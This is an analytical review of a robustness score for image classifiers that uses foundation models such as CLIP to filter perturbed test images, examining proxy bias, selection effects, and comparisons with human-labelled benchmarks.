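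An earlier version of the paper used CLIP alone. CLIP's training data contain far more pictures of some things than of others, and Zhang and colleagues found that it handled some classes much worse than others. A majority vote among three models reduces this problem, because two of them have to make the same mistake before a bad image is accepted. An attacker with access to CLIP's weights can also create images that change its answer, and the adversarially trained model offers some protection against these.

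ConvNeXt-T-CvSt isn't a foundation model in the usual sense. It was trained on the same ImageNet photographs as the models being tested, so it may share their biases. Dünkel and colleagues excluded ImageNet-trained models from the filter for their generated images to avoid this kind of bias. Using one such model among three is less risky than relying on it alone, but its vote decides the outcome whenever CLIP and CoCa disagree.

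VQGAN can change a picture so much that the proxy rejects the result, which wastes computing time. To reduce this waste, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the grid numbers of original photographs from those of restyled ones. Only 0.69% of the dimensions were strongly related to style. A faster variant of the process alters only those dimensions, which cut the ImageNet run from about 14.6 hours to 11.4.

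### The score and what moved it

FMR divides the tested model's accuracy on the perturbed images (PA) by its accuracy on clean photographs (SA, for standard accuracy):

$$\mathrm{FMR} = \frac{\mathrm{PA}}{\mathrm{SA}} \times 100\%$$

ResNet-50 classifies 76.26% of the clean photographs and 30.59% of the perturbed images correctly, so its FMR, the share of its clean accuracy that it keeps, is 30.59 / 76.26 = 40.11%. The proxy accepts only images to which it gives the source label, so it would score 100% on the images it accepts. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a low FMR as a measure of how far the tested model falls short of the foundation model.

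Dividing by clean accuracy stops a model from looking robust just because it was more accurate to begin with. But a model can raise its FMR by getting worse on clean photographs, so the score is only meaningful alongside clean accuracy. If ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell to 70% while its perturbed accuracy stayed the same, its FMR would rise to 43.7%.

The two versions of the paper make it possible to see how much the choice of proxy matters.

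| Tested model | Clean accuracy | FMR, CLIP alone | FMR, three-model vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.26% | 43.47% | 40.11% |
| ResNet-50 with Stylized-ImageNet training | 76.24% | 42.90% | 40.07% |
| ResNet-50 with Discrete Adversarial Training (DAT) | 76.57% | 71.35% | 68.66% |
| Swin | 81.67% | 69.73% | 67.26% |

The four models rank in the same order with either proxy, but every score is 2.5 to 3.4 points lower with the vote. If nothing else changed between the versions, the vote probably let some images change further than CLIP alone would have. Human labels would be needed to tell whether the lower scores are more accurate, because CLIP had been stopping too early, or less accurate, because the vote accepted images that had lost their class.

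Swin is a transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. Its FMR is far above ResNet-50's, but the design may not be the main cause. Transformers usually train on heavily modified photographs, such as two blended together or one with a patch missing, and this ResNet-50 did not. ConvNeXt is closer in design to ResNet-50 but trains with similar modifications, and its FMR with CLIP as the proxy was 58.11%, within the transformers' range of 50.55% to 69.73%. The number of attention heads, the parallel units that relate the patches, also seems to matter. When Zhang and colleagues trained versions of Swin with progressively more heads, FMR rose from 64.85% to 69.97%, although the last increase added only 0.24 points.

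The result for Stylized-ImageNet training best supports Zhang and colleagues' complaint about fixed benchmarks. This method repaints training photographs in the style of various artworks so that the network has to rely on shape instead of texture. It raises ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.20% to 45.19% but leaves its FMR almost unchanged. Training on adversarial noise has a similar effect. The researchers conclude that such methods fit ImageNet-C without making the network more robust in general.

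That may be too harsh, because a network can get better at handling noise without getting better at handling the changes that VQGAN makes, and both skills are real. The same two methods also rank highest among the ResNet-50 variants on both ImageNet-C and FMR. DAT comes first, and a combination of two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, comes second.

DAT reached 68.66%, but some of its lead may come from training on changes much like those in the test, since it uses a VQGAN to alter its training pictures.

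Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with four other generators: two diffusion models (ADM and Improved DDPM), a variational autoencoder (Efficient-VDVAE) and StyleGAN-XL. In the version with CLIP alone, the comparison covers seven ResNet-50 variants, and the top four rank in the same order with all five generators. The bottom three, plain ResNet-50 and the networks with Stylized-ImageNet or noise training, are nearly tied and change order between generators. Stylized-ImageNet training beats plain ResNet-50 with two of the five generators, and the two never differ by more than 1.2 points, so it is safer to conclude that this training brings little or no benefit here than that it does harm. DAT isn't among the seven, so the comparison can't show how much DAT's result depends on VQGAN.

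### No human check of the finished images

Neither version of the paper reports any human labelling of the generated images. The stable rankings show that the results don't depend much on the generator, but they can't replace human labelling, because the proxy could be accepting pictures from every generator that people would reject.

People would be too slow to check every step, but they could still check a sample of the finished test, which has at most one image per photograph. By labelling 300 images chosen at random, they could estimate the share of valid images to within about 6 percentage points in a few hours of work.

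One of the paper's examples shows why this would have been worth doing. When the process targeted a network trained with DeepAugment, it gave a fish skin like a chicken's, and the fish's head became "more and more chicken-like". Zhang and colleagues count the network's mistake on this image as a weakness of the network, which may be right if people still saw a fish. But the deceptive CIFAR-10 images described earlier also contained recognisable features of another animal, and people gave the same wrong answers as the model. If most people saw a chicken in this image, the proxy made the error by accepting it.

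The changes go beyond colour shifts, which people might easily ignore. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the process tends to shift colours, so they trained a CIFAR-10 network that takes only greyscale input. Its FMR on images made for it was 44.76%, lower than the ordinary network's 57.79%.

The researchers acknowledge that some images look unnatural because nothing in the optimisation rewards realism, but they argue that such images can still expose a model's reliance on misleading clues. This is a fair answer to the concern about realism, since a purple fish with odd skin is a good test image if people can tell that it's a fish. However, it doesn't address images whose subject people can't recognise.

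### Where people did check

Other researchers have used models to choose or check generated test images and then compared at least some of the results with human judgement. For ImageNet-D, Zhang, Pan and colleagues divided the work differently, using models to choose which images were hard enough and people to decide whether the labels were right. They used four models, three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50. When they tried between one and eight models, each addition made the set harder for models not used in the selection, but the effect weakened after four. Graduate students did a first round of checks before crowd workers labelled a sample. The paper doesn't define the workers' 91.09% agreement, but it is most likely the share of answers that confirmed the label.

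ImageNet-D also offers a partial check on the FMR results, because the team tested some of the same training methods on it.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | FMR, CLIP alone | Accuracy on ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.47% | 10.22% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 42.90% | 8.81% |
| Adversarial noise | 42.92% | 10.09% |
| DeepAugment | 46.33% | 9.37% |
| AugMix | 53.36% | 8.75% |

On ImageNet-D, whose images people had checked, Stylized-ImageNet and noise training again bring no benefit, which makes it less likely that the FMR finding is an artefact of the proxy. AugMix adds almost 10 points of FMR but has the lowest accuracy on ImageNet-D. However, ImageNet-D puts objects in odd settings and materials, while the FMR test uses VQGAN, which mostly alters their appearance. The accuracy differences on ImageNet-D are also small, and the team selected its images partly because a ResNet-50 got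 them wrong, so these results are too weak to show that AugMix's FMR gain is false.

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, let models handle nearly the whole process. One model writes a caption for a photograph, and a language model changes one thing in it, such as the background or an adjective. A text filter removes edits whose meaning comes too close to the class name, since these might replace the object itself. Stable Diffusion then edits the photograph to match the new caption. Finally, CLIP checks whether the picture has changed in the same direction as the text, by computing

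$$\cos\big(\phi(x') - \phi(x),\; \psi(c') - \psi(c)\big)$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the old and new pictures, $c$ and $c'$ are the captions, and $\phi$ and $\psi$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. The new picture must also be closer to the new caption than to the old one.

These image checks test whether the edit worked. They don't directly test whether the object is still there, so the label depends mainly on the text filter. When the team checked 500 caption edits by hand, the filter had a precision of 97.2% and a recall of 98.4%. However, some edits remove the object indirectly. For the class "space bar", changing "typewriter" to "stapler" leaves the class name unchanged but produces a picture without a space bar.

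Fifteen people from outside the team looked at 50 of the edited pictures and judged the original label still plausible for 95% of them. The figure was 99% when the edit changed an adjective and 93% when it changed the background or the type of picture, for example from a photograph to a sculpture. The question was fairly lenient, because someone who sees the label "dog sled" beside a picture may find it plausible even if they would be unlikely to suggest it unprompted.

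Even with a 95% confirmation rate, invalid pictures could account for much of the accuracy losses that Prabhu and colleagues measured, because the losses are small. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79.86% on the original photographs to 74.01% on the edited ones. If 5% of the edited pictures were invalid and the model got all of those wrong, its accuracy on the valid ones would be 74.01 / 0.95 = 77.9%, and the fall would shrink from almost 6 percentage points to 2. ConvNeXt's fall, from 85.42% to 81.18%, would disappear. This is the worst case, since a model may still give the source label for some invalid pictures. The 5% is also uncertain because it comes from a sample of only 50 pictures. The editing process itself seems harmless, since accuracy hardly changed when the team ran photographs through it without changing the caption.

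Dünkel and colleagues came closest to validating a proxy properly, because they compared their filter's decisions with hand labels for both the images it kept and the images it discarded. The filter runs four similarity checks on each image and discards the image if it fails at least two. Two checks use CLIP to compare the image with a sentence, once with the class name alone and once with the weather or style added. The other two compare the image with its unaltered version, one using CLIP's image features and the other using those of DINOv2, a model trained on images without text. The team set each check's threshold to catch more than 90% of the bad images. They seem to have used the same hand-labelled images to set the thresholds and to test the filter, so it may do slightly worse on new ones.

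Their results also suggest that about 4% of the images were bad before filtering, though with the published rounding the share could be anywhere from 0% to 8%. The CLIP-only filter kept 64% of the good images and removed 90% of the bad ones, and 65% of its decisions were right overall, which is possible only if nearly all the images were good. At 4%, a batch of 1,000 images would contain 40 bad ones. The combined filter would remove 35 of these along with 115 good ones, so about three-quarters of the images it discarded would be good. More than 99% of the roughly 850 images left would be valid.

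A more recent audit found a similar pattern. *VisionFoundry* (2026) uses a model to check synthetic pictures intended for training vision-language models. People reviewed a run of 140 candidates, of which the model had accepted 100 and rejected 40. They found 99 of the accepted pictures and 10 of the rejected ones correct. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement while allowing for chance, was 0.794, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model accepted one of the 31 incorrect pictures, or 3.2%, but with so few, the true rate could be as high as about 17%. The task was also easier than in the FMR protocol, because nobody had altered these pictures step by step to mislead another model.

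## What the score measures when a model selects the test images

Zhang and colleagues interpret FMR as the distance between a tested model and a foundation model, which stands in for people. The comparison is partly circular because the same foundation model also chose the test images. How much this matters depends on which images the foundation model rejects and how the tested model would have done on them.

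With the proxy as filter, accuracy on the accepted images estimates the chance that the tested model $f$ is right given that the proxy $h$ was right:

$$P\big(f(x') = y \mid h(x') = y\big)$$

Here $x'$ is the perturbed image and $y$ its source label. A tester who wants to know how well the model handles images that people still recognise needs a different quantity, where $\mathcal{O}(x')$ is the human label:

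$$P\big(f(x') = y \mid \mathcal{O}(x') = y\big)$$

The score equals the tested model's accuracy on the images that people recognise if the proxy and people accept the same images. Suppose instead that people recognise 100 images in a test and the proxy accepts only the 50 easiest of them. The tested model gets 30 of those 50 right, and would have got 5 of the other 50 right. Its score is 30 / 50 = 60%, but its accuracy on the images that people recognise is 35 / 100 = 35%.

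Suppose that the proxy also accepts 10 invalid images, and that the tested model gives the human label on each. The test counts these answers as wrong because it keeps the source label, so the score falls to 30 / 60 = 50%. This is closer to 35%, but only because two errors partly cancel. If a tester then improved the proxy so that it rejected the 10 invalid images, the score would return to 60%, further from the right answer.

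Rejecting many valid images does no harm in itself. If the proxy had accepted 50 of the 100 at random, the tested model would still have scored about 35%. The bias comes from a link between what the proxy rejects and what the tested model gets wrong. Among valid images, let $A$ mean that the proxy accepts the image and $C$ that the tested model is correct. Then

$$P(C \mid A) - P(C) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(C, A)}{P(A)}$$

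In the example, the model is correct and the proxy accepts on 30% of images. If the two were unrelated, the figure would be 0.35 × 0.5 = 17.5%. The covariance is therefore 0.125, and dividing it by the acceptance rate of 0.5 gives the excess of 25 percentage points. Acceptance and correctness were linked in at least one real test, CNS-Bench, where the good images that the CLIP-only filter removed were disproportionately hard.

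### A gap that the procedure creates

The proxy always scores 100% on the images it accepts, because it accepts only those it classifies correctly. With a three-model vote, the majority is right on every accepted image, though one member may get some of them wrong. The score therefore doesn't measure how robust the proxy is, since a poor proxy would also score 100%, on fewer or milder images.

The tested model is at a disadvantage, by contrast, because the search looks for images that mislead it. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with two ResNets trained by the same procedure, the one the search targeted scored 12 FMR points lower than the other, although there is no reason to think it is less robust. If the untargeted one had also been used as the filter, it would have scored 100%.

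Zhang and colleagues found a large gap between the tested models and the foundation model in all their experiments, and suggest that training on more diverse data improves robustness. That may well be true, but the gap is weak evidence for it because almost any proxy would have produced one. A fairer comparison would test another foundation model on the accepted images, which it had no part in choosing. Its score would be informative because it could fall below 100%. The tester could also run the search against CLIP, with people or an unrelated model as the filter, and measure how much accuracy CLIP loses.

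### The primate images

In an appendix experiment where the proxy rejected many images, Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on nine broad ImageNet classes with CLIP as the proxy. They used steps of 0.1, a hundred times the normal size, so that CLIP would reject some images at the first change.

| Class | Images CLIP accepted | ResNet-18's FMR |
|---|---|---|
| Primate | 48.00% | 62.21% |
| Fish | 76.67% | 45.33% |
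| Insect | 78.00% | 33.88% |
| Turtle | 78.67% | 29.03% |
| Frog | 80.67% | 20.34% |
| Crab | 87.33% | 19.87% |
| Cat | 94.00% | 31.55% |
| Dog | 95.33% | 17.98% |
| Bird | 96.00% | 28.13% |
| All classes | 81.63% | 30.28% |

The three classes with the lowest acceptance have the three highest scores, in the same order. The pattern is looser among the other six, but primates are far from the other classes on both measures. ResNet-18 isn't unusually accurate on clean images of primates. Its clean accuracy is 96% on both primates and crabs, but its FMR on crabs is only 19.87%.

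The researchers think the uneven mix of pictures in CLIP's training data makes the accepted images harder in some classes than in others.

The published percentages are consistent with a test that used 150 photographs per class and counted only the images CLIP accepted. If so, CLIP accepted 72 primate images and ResNet-18 classified 43 of them correctly, or 59.7%. Dividing that by the clean accuracy of 96% gives the FMR of 62.21%. Nobody knows how many of the 78 rejected images still looked like primates to people. The score is fair if none did, because CLIP was then right to reject them. But if all 78 did and ResNet-18 would have misclassified every one, its accuracy would be 43 / 150 = 28.7% and its FMR about 30%.

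Across all nine classes, CLIP rejected 248 of the 1,350 images. If all 248 were valid, the same calculation puts the true overall FMR between 24.7% and 44.6%, depending on how many of them ResNet-18 would have classified correctly. One person could label the 248 images in an afternoon, which would narrow this range a good deal.

With the normal step size, CLIP accepted 100% of the images and ResNet-18's FMR on primates fell to 27.11%. This suggests that most of the earlier advantage came from selection, since smaller changes should, if anything, be easier to withstand. However, small steps may also reach misleading changes that large ones overshoot, so comparing the two runs doesn't fully isolate the effect of selection.

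### Why 100% acceptance proves little

The acceptance rate is high because the procedure replaces a rejected version of an image with the last accepted one, so a high rate does not show that small steps keep the proxy from selecting the test images. Suppose CLIP accepts the first eleven versions of a monkey photograph and rejects the twelfth. The procedure puts the eleventh version in the test, so the photograph still counts as accepted. If a stricter proxy had rejected the third version, the second would have gone into the test, and the acceptance rate would again be 100%.

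The proxy therefore still selects the test images when the steps are small. If it is too strict, it replaces hard images with milder versions of the same photographs, which raises the tested model's score, as removing them does when the steps are large. If it is too lenient, the changes continue after people have stopped recognising the object. The acceptance rate is 100% in both cases, so it cannot show whether people would agree with the proxy. The number of steps before the first rejection would better indicate how strict the proxy is, and human labels on the final images would show whether the changes stopped at the right point.

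Another of the paper's experiments shows some sign of early stopping. Zhang and colleagues attacked the photographs with the fast gradient sign method, using a bound of 0.003, before running their usual procedure. They reasoned that if the attack had also confused CLIP, CLIP would discard heavily changed images and keep mildly changed ones, which would raise FMR. FMR rose from 57.80% to 65.79%, so by their reasoning CLIP probably did stop the process earlier, although they call the effect negligible and conclude that CLIP withstood the attack. Some of the rise may be noise, since the score of what appears to be the same network varies between 54.17% and 57.80% in other experiments.

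The 100% figure is also hard to reconcile with CLIP's accuracy on the full ImageNet test. The best of the original CLIP models classifies 76.2% of the clean photographs correctly, and this proxy is a smaller CLIP model. A strict check should have rejected the first altered version of many photographs, and the procedure returns the original when that happens. Perhaps the 100% figure includes these originals as accepted images. If the ImageNet score also includes them, the tested model gets credit for recognising unaltered photographs.

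If photographs that CLIP cannot classify don't count, FMR divides accuracy on perturbed versions of the remaining photographs by clean accuracy on all of them. ResNet-50 is right on 76.26% of the clean photographs, but suppose it is right on 85% of those that CLIP can classify. A test that left every image unchanged would then give it an FMR of 85 / 76.26 = 111%. Computing both accuracies on the same photographs would fix this with no downside.

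### The proof about variance

Zhang and colleagues accept that a proxy brings its own bias into the score, and offer a proof that this is better than relying on one fixed dataset. They imagine that all images come from a single true distribution with mean $\mu$. Each dataset $i$ gives an estimate of that mean with a collection error:

$$\hat{\mu}_i = \mu + \epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim N(0, I)$$

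An ordinary model learns from one dataset, so its estimate has variance $I$. A foundation model learns from $m$ datasets of sizes $n_1, \dots, n_m$, and its error is their weighted average. When they square this average, they drop every term that multiplies the errors of two different datasets, which leaves

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}_{\text{CLIP}}) = \frac{\sum_i n_i^2}{\left(\sum_i n_i\right)^2}\, I \;\le\; I$$

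With ten datasets of equal size, the variance is a tenth of that for a single dataset. Both estimates are right on average, so the foundation model's lower variance makes its estimate better. A similar argument covers the spread of the distribution, $\Sigma$. Its last line gives $\Sigma$ as the upper limit on the variance, but the preceding steps give $\Sigma^2$, the same as for a single dataset. The second argument therefore shows only that the foundation model does no worse.

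The result for the mean is correct under its assumptions, but they exclude the problem at issue. Dropping the mixed terms requires the errors of different datasets to be independent. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance for equal-sized datasets is

$$\frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}\, I$$

With 100 datasets and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.505 times that of a single dataset. Adding more datasets with the same correlation cannot bring this ratio below 0.5.

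The errors must also average to zero. If people rarely post pictures of dimly lit or half-hidden monkeys online, every web dataset is biased in the same direction, which amounts to adding a constant $b$ to each estimate. Averaging over more datasets reduces the variance but does not remove $b$, so the estimate would still be wrong. The primate results suggest that CLIP has an error of this kind.

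The proof also concerns the average image, while a filter has to determine whether one altered picture still shows a monkey. A model could estimate $\mu$ perfectly and still place the boundary between monkey and non-monkey differently from people. So the proof gives a reason to expect varied data to make a model steadier, but it doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that bias towards foundation models is preferable to bias towards fixed datasets.

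### People select images too

The protocol also works with people as the judge, and Zhang and colleagues write that FMR would then compare the tested model with human perception. This is a good reply to the objection that the score uses the wrong condition, because using human judges replaces $h(x') = y$ with $\mathcal{O}(x') = y$. But the built-in gap would remain, because the people who accepted the images would also score 100% on them by construction. A fair human benchmark would need a second group who had not seen the images.

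Fixed benchmarks also have selection effects, which can be large even when people filter the images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected candidate photographs from Flickr and asked crowd workers which ones showed a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set than on the old one.

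The team also made two versions with stricter filters. *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids* (2022) reports the accuracy of one ResNet-50 on all three.

| How the images were chosen | ResNet-50's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Selection frequencies matched to the original ImageNet | 63.3% |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 72.7% |
| The ten most-selected images in each class | 78.1% |

Every row uses the same network and the same pool of candidates, but the score varies by almost 15 points depending on the filter. The objection that a proxy changes the score by filtering images therefore applies to these human filters too.

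Much of the fall on the matched set turned out to be a statistical effect of the filter. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains this with two piles of coins, one of fair coins and one of rigged coins that always land heads. If every coin is flipped ten times, a few fair coins will land heads every time and look just like the rigged ones, but more flips would reveal the difference. Similarly, only about ten workers judged each picture, so some mediocre Flickr pictures got high selection frequencies by luck, and Recht and colleagues matched them with ImageNet pictures that really were clear.

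Engstrom and colleagues then asked 40 new workers about each picture. In the earlier measurements, the new set had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the original set, at 73% against 71%. In the new measurements, its average was lower, at 80.7% against 85.2%. Once they corrected for this, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point fall in accuracy remained unexplained.

The coin problem also affects a proxy, because many of the images in an FMR test have only narrowly passed, but the remedy is different. With human workers, much of the error is chance, and more workers reduce it. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the fall in accuracy grew from 12% to 14%. Running CLIP on the same image again gives the same answer, so exposing its mistakes requires a different judge.

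*What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) gives a more general account of when selection distorts a dataset. It describes an attempt to recreate ImageNet from 400 million web images, choosing pictures by their accompanying text alone. The pictures within each class were more varied than ImageNet's, and models trained on ImageNet were less accurate on them. When the choice depends only on text, a picture's appearance can affect selection only through that text. ImageNet's makers had people look at the pictures, so unusual ones were more likely to be left out. A proxy filter also selects pictures by their appearance, which the tested model has already influenced through the search. Selection can therefore distort the score in more ways than in an ordinary benchmark.

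### Do rankings survive?

A bias of 25 points doesn't matter for a ranking if every model gets the same 25 points. The best defence of FMR may therefore be that it puts models in the right order, even if the scores themselves are off. There is good evidence for this kind of stability in fixed benchmarks. On the new ImageNet test set, Recht and colleagues found almost the same order as on the old one, and a simple line predicts the new accuracy:

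$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) collects other cases in which absolute accuracy fell sharply but the ranking of models stayed the same. One is ImageNot, an alternative to ImageNet. Six well-known learning algorithms that had raised accuracy on ImageNet brought similar gains when researchers trained them on ImageNot.

Selection by a model can break this pattern because it can favour some tested models more than others. Among the same 100 valid images, a second tested model might correctly classify 25 of the 50 easy images and 20 of the 50 hard ones. It would then score 45% on the images that people recognise, against 35% for the first model. But the proxy removes the hard images, where the second model has its advantage. On the easy images that remain, the second model scores 50% and the first scores 60%.

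Research on language models has found this sort of instability. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 models to each remove easy questions from four test sets, then compared all the models on the remaining questions. The models' ranking depended on which model did the filtering. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest filter was applied. Filtering also left a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed.

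This tests FMR only indirectly, because Phang and colleagues removed the questions that the filtering model could answer, whereas the FMR proxy keeps the images it can recognise. They also point out that when all scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few answers can change the ranking. On the two tests where scores stayed further apart, stronger models still tended to rank higher. Large differences are probably more reliable under FMR too. Selection would have to favour one ResNet-50 variant over another by 28 points to explain DAT's lead over the plain network. The 0.04-point difference between the plain network and the one with Stylized-ImageNet training is too small to attribute to any particular cause.

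### Different images for each model

Recht and colleagues compared all their models on the same images, and so did Phang and colleagues after each round of filtering. FMR gives each model different images, so their findings about the order of models may not apply to it. The proxy is meant to make the scores comparable, but it only checks whether an image still shows its class, so one model's images can be harder than another's. The search follows the tested model's own gradient. If that gradient gives poor directions, the search finds weaker images and the model looks more robust than it is.

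The transfer experiment, which includes the twin ResNets, shows how much it matters which network the search targets. Zhang and colleagues produced images against one CIFAR-10 ResNet and tested eight other networks on the same images. The last column gives the plain accuracy on these images, which is FMR multiplied by clean accuracy.

| Network | Clean accuracy | FMR | Accuracy on the perturbed images |
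|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (target of the search) | 95.38% | 54.17% | 51.7% |
| VGG | 93.54% | 70.57% | 66.0% |
| MobileNet | 91.63% | 68.72% | 63.0% |
| EfficientNet | 91.37% | 68.48% | 62.6% |
| PreActResNet | 94.06% | 67.25% | 63.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 95.06% | 66.68% | 63.4% |
| DenseNet | 95.26% | 66.43% | 63.3% |
| ResNet (trained again) | 94.67% | 66.23% | 62.7% |
| SimpleDLA | 92.25% | 66.16% | 61.0% |

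All nine networks lose a lot of accuracy, so the images are hard in general, not just for the network that guided the search. This supports the researchers' suggestion that their method could also produce fixed benchmarks. But the choice of target affects FMR far more here than the choice of architecture. The eight other networks differ by at most 4.4 points, while the ResNet used as the target scores 12 points lower than its twin.

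The ranking of the eight networks is also fragile. MobileNet comes second by FMR but fifth by plain accuracy, and EfficientNet drops from third to seventh, because both have low clean accuracy and FMR divides by it. According to Recht and colleagues, a test with 10,000 images has a margin of error of up to about one percentage point. Six of the eight are within one point of each other in plain accuracy, so only VGG's lead and SimpleDLA's last place look reliable.

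This experiment has only one target, so it cannot show whether the order would change with another. The CIFAR-10 comparisons between an ordinary network and three rivals can, because Zhang and colleagues also tested the ordinary network on the images aimed at each rival. These are the plain accuracies, again calculated from the published FMR:

| Rival | On images aimed at the ordinary network | On images aimed at the rival |
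|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | ordinary 55.1%, rival 82.2% | ordinary 59.5%, rival 56.7% |
| Network trained on perturbed images | ordinary 55.1%, rival 77.9% | ordinary 64.6%, rival 60.8% |
| Greyscale network | ordinary 55.1%, rival 61.8% | ordinary 64.4%, rival 41.9% |

In all three pairs, the network the search targeted does worse. By FMR, the adversarially trained network and the one trained on perturbed images score higher than the ordinary network on both sets, but only because their clean accuracy is about 8 to 10 points lower. Whether the greyscale network or the ordinary one ranks higher depends on the set, by either measure.

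When each network is tested on its own images, as the protocol intends, the adversarially trained network beats the ordinary one in FMR and, narrowly, in plain accuracy. It also loses much less accuracy on the ordinary network's images than the ordinary network loses on those of the adversarially trained one. These results make a decent case that it is more robust. The greyscale network's result is harder to interpret. That network may be less robust, or its gradient may just have guided the search better, and results on its own images can't show which.

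A fixed set of images doesn't fully solve this. Zhang and colleagues released two such sets, one aimed at ConvNeXt and the other at ViT, a vision transformer. Each set is probably harder for its target than for other networks. Comparing two models on images aimed at a third would avoid putting either at this disadvantage, as long as the third isn't much more similar to one than to the other.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (November 2026), an agent benchmark, includes a check of this kind. It scores each system on its own set of tasks, so it also repeats every pairwise comparison using only the tasks that both systems could solve alone. The higher-ranked system won in 294 of 300 pairs. The equivalent for FMR would be to run all eight ResNet-50 variants on all eight sets of images. This would take 56 more test runs but no new searches, because the images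 already exist.

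## How closely models agree with people on degraded images

A model used to filter images biases a robustness score when it keeps different images from the ones people would keep. Comparing its accuracy with people's won't reveal this, because two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different images. Suppose a person and a model each recognise the object in 80 of 100 blurred photographs. The model would keep the same photographs as the person only if both failed on the same 20. If their failures didn't overlap at all, it would keep all 20 photographs in which the person couldn't recognise the object and reject 20 in which the person could.

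### Measuring shared mistakes

In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared people with neural networks on distorted photographs, when people still did far better. In 2020 they introduced error consistency, which measures how much two observers tend to be right and wrong on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would predict. According to Li and colleagues, by 2021 Geirhos's group had found that the gap between people and networks was narrowing on this measure too.

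The calculation starts from the observed agreement $p_{\text{obs}}$, the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. If observers $A$ and $B$ have accuracies $p_A$ and $p_B$ and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected agreement is

$$p_{\text{exp}} = p_A\,p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa for these two quantities:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

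In the example, both accuracies are 0.8, so the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The result then depends on how many photographs both observers get wrong.

| Both wrong | Both right | Observed agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 14 | 74 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

An answer is "right" here if it matches the source label. Error consistency between a proxy and the majority of people therefore also measures how well the filter's decisions agree with the correct ones, corrected for chance. At an error consistency of 0.63, the filter in the example would accept 6 invalid images and reject 6 valid ones.

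Unequal accuracies limit how high kappa can go. If a person recognises 50% of the images and a model recognises 90%, kappa cannot exceed 0.2, even if the model recognises every image that the person does. A low kappa may therefore only mean that the model is much better at the task. This is a strength in a model being tested, but a proxy with the same advantage would accept images that people can't recognise.

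A labeller also has to give the same wrong answers as people. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) measures this with misclassification agreement, another kappa, which is based on how often two observers choose the same wrong class on the images they both get wrong. If a person and a model both misclassify the same 14 images and choose the same wrong class on 7 of them, and chance would produce agreement on 10%, the misclassification agreement is (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.44. A proxy with high error consistency and low misclassification agreement could be a good filter, but it would be a poor labeller for images whose class has changed.

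People don't fully agree with each other either, because they guess, lose concentration or click the wrong icon. Researchers call the average agreement between pairs of people the human–human ceiling and use it to judge whether a model's agreement with people is high or low.

A model can exceed the ceiling, though. Suppose that 80% of people recognise each image in one half of a test and 20% recognise each image in the other half. Two people chosen at random will have an error consistency of 0.36. A model that gets the whole first half right and the whole second half wrong will reach 0.6 with a random person, because it always agrees with the majority and makes no careless mistakes. A model at the ceiling predicts one person's successes and failures as well as another person would, but a good proxy should be able to do better.

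### Two experiments with opposite results

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, recruited 7,718 people online to classify photographs with 14 types of corruption, most of them noise or blur. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise to interrupt further visual processing, and participants chose one of 16 classes. They gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted images and 50,000 on the originals.

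Shen and colleagues used a standard measure of image quality to rate the damage to each image from 0 (none) to 1 (all visual information gone), then plotted accuracy against damage. They counted a model as matching people only if its curve never fell below the human one. None of the 21 models met this standard for accuracy. With Gaussian noise, the three best models overtook people only when the damage exceeded 0.85. The gap between models and people was widest for blur. CLIP ViT-B/32, which Zhang and colleagues used in their three-model proxy, was among the 21 models tested but not among the best three.

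The best models matched people in prediction consistency, which measures how often the answer stays the same after the corruption, whether or not it was right. This measure seems closer to what a validity check needs because it doesn't depend on the source label. However, no participant saw the same photograph twice, so the human figure must compare answers from different people. Ordinary disagreement between people therefore counts as inconsistency, while each model is compared only with itself. This probably explains why every model appeared more consistent than people when Gaussian noise was weak.

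LAION-C seems to show the opposite. In its laboratory experiment, Li and colleagues showed each image for 2.5 seconds and gave the 19 participants another 2 seconds to choose a class. The last column of the table shows EVA-G, the model with the highest overall score.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | GPT-4o | EVA-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 42.8% | 48.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
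| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 65.1% | 70.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 80.1% | 97.2% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 54.2% | 81.0% |
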